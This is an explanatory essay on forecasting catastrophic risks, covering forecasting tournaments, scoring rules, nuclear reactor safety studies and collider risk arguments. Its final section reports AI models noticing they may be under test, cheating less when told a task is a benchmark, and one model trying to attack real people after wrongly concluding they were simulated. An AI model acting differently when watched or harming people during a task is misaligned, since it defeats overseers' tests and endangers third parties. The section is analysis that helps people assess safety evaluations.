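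The Forecasting Research Institute published its data and code, so critics can check the calculations or propose better cruxes. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The subtitle is fair, but the study did rule out one easy explanation for the disagreement, that the sceptics did not know the arguments. They had spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and could explain why other people were worried.

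### Agreeing on a list

Rivals can also look for points of agreement without running a study. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. The same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. In November 2025 authors from both sides published a joint statement of what they agreed on.

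Both sides agreed that AI as capable as people in every area would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody had worked out how to make AI reliably do what people intend. They also wanted AI companies to be more open, and governments to watch for secret, rapid gains in AI abilities.

Writing this statement took far less effort than eight weeks of moderated debate, and officials could use it straight away, because they could require companies to disclose more without first deciding which side was right about the future. But neither side committed to changing its risk estimate if a particular thing happened by a particular date. The statement showed outsiders where the two sides already agreed, but not what would make either of them more or less worried.

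## What can forecasting tournaments show about a catastrophe that has not happened?

The two sides of the AI debate could sign their joint statement without giving any probabilities. In a forecasting tournament, participants must give probabilities for defined questions, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. If one camp's forecasts are consistently more accurate, outsiders have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its arguments or interests. But nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so researchers have looked for other ways to judge such forecasts.

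### Scoring a forecast

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance scores 0.7² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry.

Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance is 30%. If they say so, they can expect an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If they say 10% to sound calm, their expected score worsens to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Saying 50% to sound alarmed costs them just as much. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if people always expect their best score from reporting what they believe. For someone who believes p and reports r, the expected Brier score is:

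p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The p(1 − p) term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The rest is a penalty for misreporting, which an honest forecaster doesn't incur.

Tournament scoring does not reward honest forecasts of extinction. Forecasts can be scored only if someone survives, and in all those futures extinction has not happened, so the best score goes to whoever said 0%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% and wants to win should say 0%.

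Asking about a disaster that leaves survivors only partly solves the problem. Few people will work harder today for a prize awarded in 2100, and the result would probably be weak evidence anyway. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by only 1.03 to one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

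### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes one way to score forecasts on questions that nobody can check. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate teams, and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If people expect the other team to research a question carefully, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

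Karger and colleagues tested this in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people to forecast figures such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. They told some people that the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100, others that the money would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest that the winners would be drawn at random. By the main measure, the people predicting the superforecasters were about as accurate as those predicting the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the people in the random draw. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, the people predicting outcomes did slightly better than those predicting the superforecasters.

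However, the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for a prize that depended on what happened, so anyone who predicted them well was predicting people who had a reason to get the facts right. Neither team's forecasts of extinction by 2100 would be scored against the outcome, and each team would be guessing what the other would guess.

To illustrate the danger of rewarding agreement, Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number they settle on, none can gain by switching alone. The careful answer wins if everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the work, and if everyone who does the work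 expects the others to reach the same answer. The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk, since participants' estimates in the 2023 study of cruxes still differed by more than a hundredfold after eight weeks.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared mistake. Suppose both teams put a danger at 20%, and one member finds good evidence that it is only 5%. If that person expects the other team to stay at 20%, they will score higher by reporting 20%. The same happens if both teams say 0.4% and one member finds good evidence for 5%.

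Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a document that one forecaster has found, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it. This helps when the evidence is obscure, but not when the other team has read it and wrongly dismissed it. A community that paid its members for predicting each other's estimates would discourage the first person to change their mind, whether their new estimate was lower or higher.

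### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. Both groups answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They discussed those forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their forecasts again. The institute couldn't score answers to the distant questions against outcomes, so it asked people to predict other participants' answers. It also offered money for persuading others.

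The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

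According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This does not show that the superforecasters' estimates were more accurate, because predicting what people think is a different skill from predicting disasters. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own estimate was already close to the group's median would predict that median well without any special skill.

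### What the first scores showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how participants did on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both the superforecasters and the domain experts had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

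| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

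Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. In all these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

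Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score about 97% of participants would beat. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

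The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will keep scoring well until a catastrophe happens. So a good score over three years without a catastrophe is poor evidence that someone can judge the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the long-range risks. For each risk, the correlation between accuracy and estimate was close to zero and not statistically significant.

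### Why neither camp's number wins

A reader could prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their long record on other questions, or the experts' 3% because they forecast the four AI results better. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI questions gives about 65 to one in the experts' favour, but this assumes that the results are independent. One cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, could explain most of them, so the true ratio is probably much closer to that for a single question.

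Even 65 to one would be evidence about how quickly AI is improving, not whether it will kill everyone. Suppose a superforecaster had thought there was a 20% chance of very powerful AI this century and a 2% chance that it would then cause extinction, for an overall risk of 0.4%. If the recent results persuaded them that such AI was 80% likely, their estimate of the overall risk would rise to 1.6%. To reach 3%, they would also have to decide that powerful AI is more dangerous than they had thought, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is weak evidence of that.

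The lack of a correlation also doesn't show that the truth lies halfway between the groups. An outsider who thinks each group is equally likely to be right could average their estimates, which gives about 1.7%. But the equal weighting would be the outsider's own judgement, because the tournament didn't measure how likely either group was to be right about extinction.

More forecasts can be checked in 2030, though some results will be much more informative than others. For example, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, existed. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he did say so, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he did not, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

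### Auditing how an estimate moves

Outsiders can learn something from how a forecaster revises an estimate, even if they never find out whether it was right. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that compares how much a forecaster's estimates move with how much their uncertainty falls. The test starts from the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the forecaster expects to hold later.

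An auditor measures movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. The uncertainty of an estimate p is p(1 − p), which is also the unavoidable part of the Brier score. It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

Suppose the estimate is p today and will be q after the next piece of evidence. Nobody knows q yet, but its average has to be p. Expanding the square gives:

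average of (q − p)² = average of q² − 2p × p + p² = average of q² − p²

The expected fall in uncertainty is:

p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = p − p² − p + average of q² = average of q² − p²

The two are equal at every step, so their totals over a series of revisions are also equal. A group of forecasters that moves more than this on average is probably reacting to noise, and one that moves less is probably ignoring evidence.

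The group from earlier puts a risk at 10% and is waiting for a test result. It sees a 20% chance that the result will raise its estimate to 30% and an 80% chance that the result will lower it to 5%.

| Result | Probability | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate rises to 30% | 20% | 0.0400 | −0.1200 |
| Estimate falls to 5% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

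The amount an estimate moves and the uncertainty removed match only on average. When the estimate falls to 5%, the group appears to have moved far too little for the uncertainty it removed, although it did nothing wrong. This happens whenever a forecaster starts below 50% and revises the estimate downward once. An auditor who looked only at dangers whose estimates had fallen would therefore wrongly conclude that honest forecasters update too little, so the sample has to include dangers whose estimates rose.

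Movement in a forecast can be measured by adding up the squares of its changes. By this measure, a forecaster who goes from 10% to 20% and back has moved by 0.02 without reducing their uncertainty. Although this looks suspicious, an honest forecaster could do it after getting alarming news one year and reassuring news the next. An honest forecaster who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of at most 0.09, however many revisions they make. They have at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times that, or 1.8. Reaching 1.8 would take 180 swings between 10% and 20%, at 0.01 each, so a single series of forecasts is enough to catch only very erratic forecasters.

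The number of series an auditor needs depends on how badly the forecasters behave and how much luck affects the results. Suppose an auditor has forecasts for many unrelated dangers. Each estimate starts at 5%, and ten years later everyone learns at once whether the disaster will happen. In the meantime, the forecaster moves between 5% and 10% every year for no good reason, which adds 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 to the movement in each series. But about one disaster in 20 does happen, and the jump from 5% to 100% adds about 0.9 to the movement in that series. Because luck causes so much variation, the auditor would need about 480 series to have an 80% chance of detecting the needless movement at the usual 5% significance level.

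No research community that studies risk has 480 unrelated dangers to study. Asking 480 people about the same danger doesn't help much, since they all respond to the same news. A community could instead have its members make forecasts on hundreds of ordinary questions and audit those forecasts. This would show whether its members tend to overreact in general, although they might behave differently on questions about their own field.

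The test also can't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. Someone who says 0.001% every year, whatever happens, passes because neither their estimate nor their uncertainty changes. The event and the deadline have to stay the same, because a question about a disaster "in the next 12 months" covers a different period each time someone asks it.

### Asking the same people again

Since mid-2025 the institute has surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding paper, reports that the panel's 339 experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

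In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people, 74%, stayed within one point of their first answer. The rest changed by more than a point, with 15% going up and 11% going down.

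The institute compared answers from the same people, so newcomers can't explain the rise. But the rise was in how important they expected AI to be, not how dangerous. The institute found that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

AI researchers' forecasts have also changed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation, the expected time until AI could match people fell by one to five decades, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants from six leading publishing venues, while the 2022 survey had about 700 from two, so some of the change could have come from asking different people. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024.

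The new forecasts still underestimated the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median researcher in the 2024 survey didn't expect AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize calibre until about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annual revenues of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Faster progress fits Todd's 2025 argument that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But Todd also acknowledges giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and points out that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

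### Has the estimated danger risen or fallen?

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In September the institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models, which it describes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

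| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% for 2100 is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, but this doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups contain different people. The 2022 figure came from a few dozen AI specialists in a tournament about existential risk, while the newer panel also includes economists and technologists. One survey of the new panel can't show whether its members' estimates are rising or falling.

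The experts' answers imply that their risk estimates should rise if they come to expect faster progress. Suppose progress will be either slow or rapid. The experts' figures for 2050 are a 5% risk if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Someone who accepted those figures and thought rapid progress 25% likely would put the overall risk at 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. If the autumn's results in mathematics raised their probability of rapid progress to 50%, their risk estimate should rise to 3%. They could still keep it at 2% if they had also seen good evidence that rapid progress was less dangerous than they had thought.

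These figures don't show how much slowing AI down would reduce the danger. Karger and colleagues give the example that people might predict more COVID-19 deaths if a government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them when an outbreak is bad. Likewise, forecasters might expect more danger in a world with rapid AI progress partly because such a world would probably have weaker regulation. To estimate the effect of a policy, Karger and colleagues asked people to imagine a government introducing it immediately, with everything else unchanged.

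The panel's forecasts of smaller disasters can be scored sooner than its forecasts of extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event did happen in that period, the median expert thought there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Together, these answers imply about a 31% chance by 2035. The outcome will be better evidence about the panel's judgement of AI accidents than about its judgement of extinction.

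### When the forecasters are machines

AI models have caught up with skilled people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters that summer, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. But both people and AI models have trouble forecasting AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that in the summer the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem during the year.

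The AI models' higher estimates of catastrophe aren't independent confirmation that the danger is large, because the models were trained on human writing, including arguments about AI risk, and can search for existing forecasts before they answer. Their estimates also varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

The main advantage of AI models for an auditor is that they can answer many questions repeatedly without fatigue. The Forecasting Research Institute runs them every week, according to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). An auditor could check how each model's estimates for a fixed date, such as 2050, change over time, alongside its answers to hundreds of other questions. Weekly forecasts may also reveal overreaction, because most weeks bring only weak evidence, and people tend to overreact to weak evidence.

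The published headline figure is harder to audit. It is the median of four models' estimates, and a median can break the rule about expected estimates even when every forecaster follows it. The institute also chooses the models by their scores on a measure of AI ability, so it will replace them as better ones come out. If the figure then falls from 6% to 4%, readers won't know whether reassuring news lowered it or the new model gives lower estimates than the old one. The institute could find out by running both models side by side for a few months before retiring the old one.

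## When is a lowered estimate false reassurance?

A false reassurance is a low or lowered estimate of a danger that proves wrong. For example, if a published risk figure falls only because someone replaced one AI forecaster with another, people may relax although the danger hasn't changed. British ministers gave a false reassurance when they promised that beef was safe, but they offered no number for anyone to check. American nuclear regulators did publish numbers, so outside reviewers could work out what was wrong with them.

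### The reactor study of 1975

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

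In 1972 the commission began a study to calculate the risk. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. Their team used fault trees, diagrams of the combinations of small failures that could cause a large one. Suppose a pump and its backup each fail once in every 1,000 times operators need them. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million times. But if a fire disables both pumps once in 10,000 times, the true chance is about 100 times higher.

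Some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC released its *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called the Rasmussen report, in October 1975. The press release put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

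### Withdrawn ten weeks before an accident

Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired a committee overseeing nuclear power, had misgivings about the report, especially its executive summary. In response, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members came from universities, national laboratories, the Environmental Protection Agency and the electricity industry's research institute.

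The group reported in September 1978. It praised the fault-tree method and called the study the most complete picture of reactor accidents available. But it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated their margins of error. Data were often inadequate, and the team couldn't quantify failures with a common cause, such as a fire that disables both pumps. The study's staff had also evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. Lewis said the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe rather than a summary.

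Understating the margin of error can make a danger look smaller even if the central estimate is right. Suppose the central estimate for an accident is one in 10,000 per year, but the true figure could just as easily be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The average of the three is about one in 2,700, so a government that planned for one in 10,000 would prepare for too little risk.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the Rasmussen report's average risk was probably 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low, but that its error bars were 13 times too small. Critics who thought the report had underestimated the danger also found it overconfident.

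In January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings. The NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. The NRC no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable. It told its staff to send the review to everyone known to have received the original study, and not to distribute the summary again without the review. But it kept the parts of the study that had enough data behind them, and it supported wider use of the study's method.

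That week, *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, described the withdrawal as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear energy. Then, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. The NRC would have looked much worse if it had still been defending the summary, and withdrawing it in April would have looked like damage control.

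One accident could not show that the risk estimates were wrong, but an honest margin of error would have made it easier to interpret. Suppose a study's central estimate is one serious accident in 20,000 reactor-years, and the first happens after 500. At that rate, the chance of an accident so early was only 2.5%, so the study looks badly wrong. At a rate ten times higher, the chance would have been about 22%. If the authors had included that rate in their range, readers could have moved towards the upper end without dismissing the whole study.

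### Less iodine than expected

Three Mile Island also gave researchers a reason to lower an estimate. Most regulations assumed that a severe accident would release all of a reactor's noble gases, half its iodine and 1% of its other radioactive products. The damaged reactor leaked only about one ten-millionth of its iodine, according to Levi in *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants*. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the containment building around the reactor held, and the worst accidents would be those in which containment failed.

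Researchers soon argued that releases would be much smaller even then. In *Realistic Estimates of the Consequences of Nuclear Accidents*, a 1980 paper from the electricity industry's research institute, Levenson and Rahn complained that both sides had argued about how often a large release would happen without working out how large it could be. In 1984 a committee of the American Nuclear Society concluded that the Rasmussen report's release estimates should generally fall by more than a factor of ten, and perhaps by several factors of ten. An industry-funded group also expected much lower releases and said existing plants needed no major changes.

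These researchers knew reactors well, but many worked in an industry that would gain from lower figures. In 1983 the NRC had asked the American Physical Society for an independent review. Richard Wilson of Harvard chaired the panel, which reported in February 1985. Some members had worked at nuclear laboratories, so the panel wasn't entirely detached either.

The panel accepted three reasons for expecting less radioactivity to escape in many accidents. First, tests on scale models suggested that containment buildings could withstand about 2.5 to 4 times their design pressure, so any that failed would probably take tens of hours to do so. By then, much of the radioactive material would have settled. Second, the Rasmussen team had assumed that iodine would be a gas, but newer evidence showed that in steam it mostly combines with caesium to form a salt that dissolves in water. Third, pools,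 ice beds and neighbouring buildings could trap material on its way out.

However, the panel called it "impossible to make the sweeping generalization" that releases would always be small. In one possible accident, the molten core burns through its steel vessel and reacts with the concrete floor. Gases from the concrete bubble through the melt and carry out elements such as lanthanum, which engineers had often assumed would not escape. Even a small release of lanthanum would matter, because 0.1% of the core's lanthanum gives someone five miles downwind the same dose as 4% of its iodine. Some preliminary calculations for such accidents gave larger releases than the Rasmussen report had. Radioactivity might also bypass the containment building, for example through a broken pipe or a door left open.

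William Stratton, who chaired the American Nuclear Society's committee, knew about these possibilities and considered them unlikely. The American Physical Society's physicists looked at much the same evidence and didn't prove him wrong, but they listed which accidents the lower estimates were well supported for and which they weren't. They also asked that outsiders be given access to the computer codes, after finding that different people using the same code could get very different answers. *Radionuclide release from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* tells readers to cite its detailed conclusions and not its executive summary, an instruction that might have helped the NRC avoid some trouble in 1975.

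An NRC official told Levi that the new understanding might shrink the emergency planning zone around a plant from ten miles to five or six. Applying a general reduction to every accident could therefore have left people seven miles away without an evacuation plan for the accidents where the reduction was wrong.

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and released enormous amounts of radioactive material. An international group was then preparing its own report on releases from Western-style reactors, and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, postponed its publication. Chernobyl had a different design and no comparable containment building, so the accident didn't refute the lower estimates for American plants. But anyone who had told the public that reactor accidents release little radioactivity would have had to explain why Chernobyl released so much.

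### The chance that the argument is wrong

Reactor engineers could at least compare some of their assumptions with accidents and experiments. For stranger dangers, a low estimate may rest on a single chain of reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the argument that Lipsitch and Inglesby later used against Fouchier, that such an estimate holds only if the reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

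P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion. It has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in 10,000. The sum is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The total risk is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. If the researchers refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 1%. Asking someone else to look for mistakes would do far more good.

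The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues used one in 1,000 in their example, which brings the total risk to about one in a million. The evidence on how often arguments fail is better. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

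Even careful experts working on a dangerous problem make such mistakes. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. Extremely high estimates have the opposite problem, because a flaw can lower them much more than it can raise them. Suppose an argument puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 20%. The overall probability is about 92%.

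The formula matters when someone has proposed a specific way for an action to cause a disaster. It isn't a reason to avoid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out.

### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

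Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, some people feared it might create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. One safety study used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

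Part of the case for the collider's safety had a flaw. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. But if they had destroyed it, nobody would be here to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw after the collider had been running for five years. When they allowed for it, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The physicists who had judged the collider safe were probably right, but they had relied partly on a flawed argument.

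The next worry was that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. In a talk at Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure that an argument is correct, so the figure is almost no guide to the total risk.

Mangano's written case, with Steven Giddings, is much better than that number. They made three arguments, each of which still applies if the ones before it fail:

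1. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth, so the planet's survival suggests they are harmless.
3. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

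If each of the three arguments had a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. A shared mistake would invalidate this calculation, as with the indirect tests of mirror bacteria. The third argument helps because it depends on observations of old stars, so a mistake about evaporation wouldn't affect it.

Ord and colleagues agreed that the combination was significantly stronger than any one argument, but they didn't think it should settle the question. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and that the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the case was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for such a low figure. Physicists might reply that the long record of cosmic-ray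 collisions provides one, though that record is also part of the safety case they were being asked to doubt.

### Lucky escapes

People can also reassure themselves simply because nothing terrible has happened yet. In Dillon and Tinsley (2008), *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a manager whose project had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one whose project failed.

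In further experiments, people who learned about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made the first group feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone could therefore keep quoting the same risk estimate while becoming more reckless.

A near miss can be a reason to raise the estimate. Suppose a safety valve sticks in either 1% or 10% of flights, and engineers consider the two rates equally likely. A stuck valve causes a crash half the time, so they estimate the risk of a crash at 2.75% per flight. Then a valve sticks, but the aircraft lands safely. The higher rate is now ten times as likely as the lower one, and their estimate rises to about 4.6%. An official who recorded only that the aircraft had landed would probably lower the estimate.

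Three Mile Island was also a near miss, and it justified moving two estimates in opposite directions. A partial meltdown so early in nuclear power's history suggested that meltdowns were more common than previously estimated. The tiny release of radiation suggested that a meltdown inside an intact containment building would do less harm. Whether the estimate of total risk should rise or fall depended on how often containment buildings would fail, which the accident couldn't show.

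### When an AI model suspects a test

An unusual weakness of AI safety tests is that a model may act differently if it detects one, whereas a reactor component behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

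Suppose a model takes a test as strong as the strong soil microbe test. A dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, so a pass lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 1.1%. But if a dangerous model detects the test half the time and always behaves well when it does, it passes 55% of the time, and a pass lowers the estimate only to 5.9%. If it detects the test 96% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.9%.

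That last figure is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing its behaviour. It might also consider this during ordinary work, and if it did so equally often, its suspicion would not help it tell a test from real use.

Suspecting a test seems to change some models' behaviour more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

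*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The correct purpose and a false purpose moved the results in opposite directions. So when a model recognises a test, the results can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one.

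Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even if the model appears to have thought nothing was real. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the situation was recreated, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that can mistake real people for part of a test might do the same in ordinary use.

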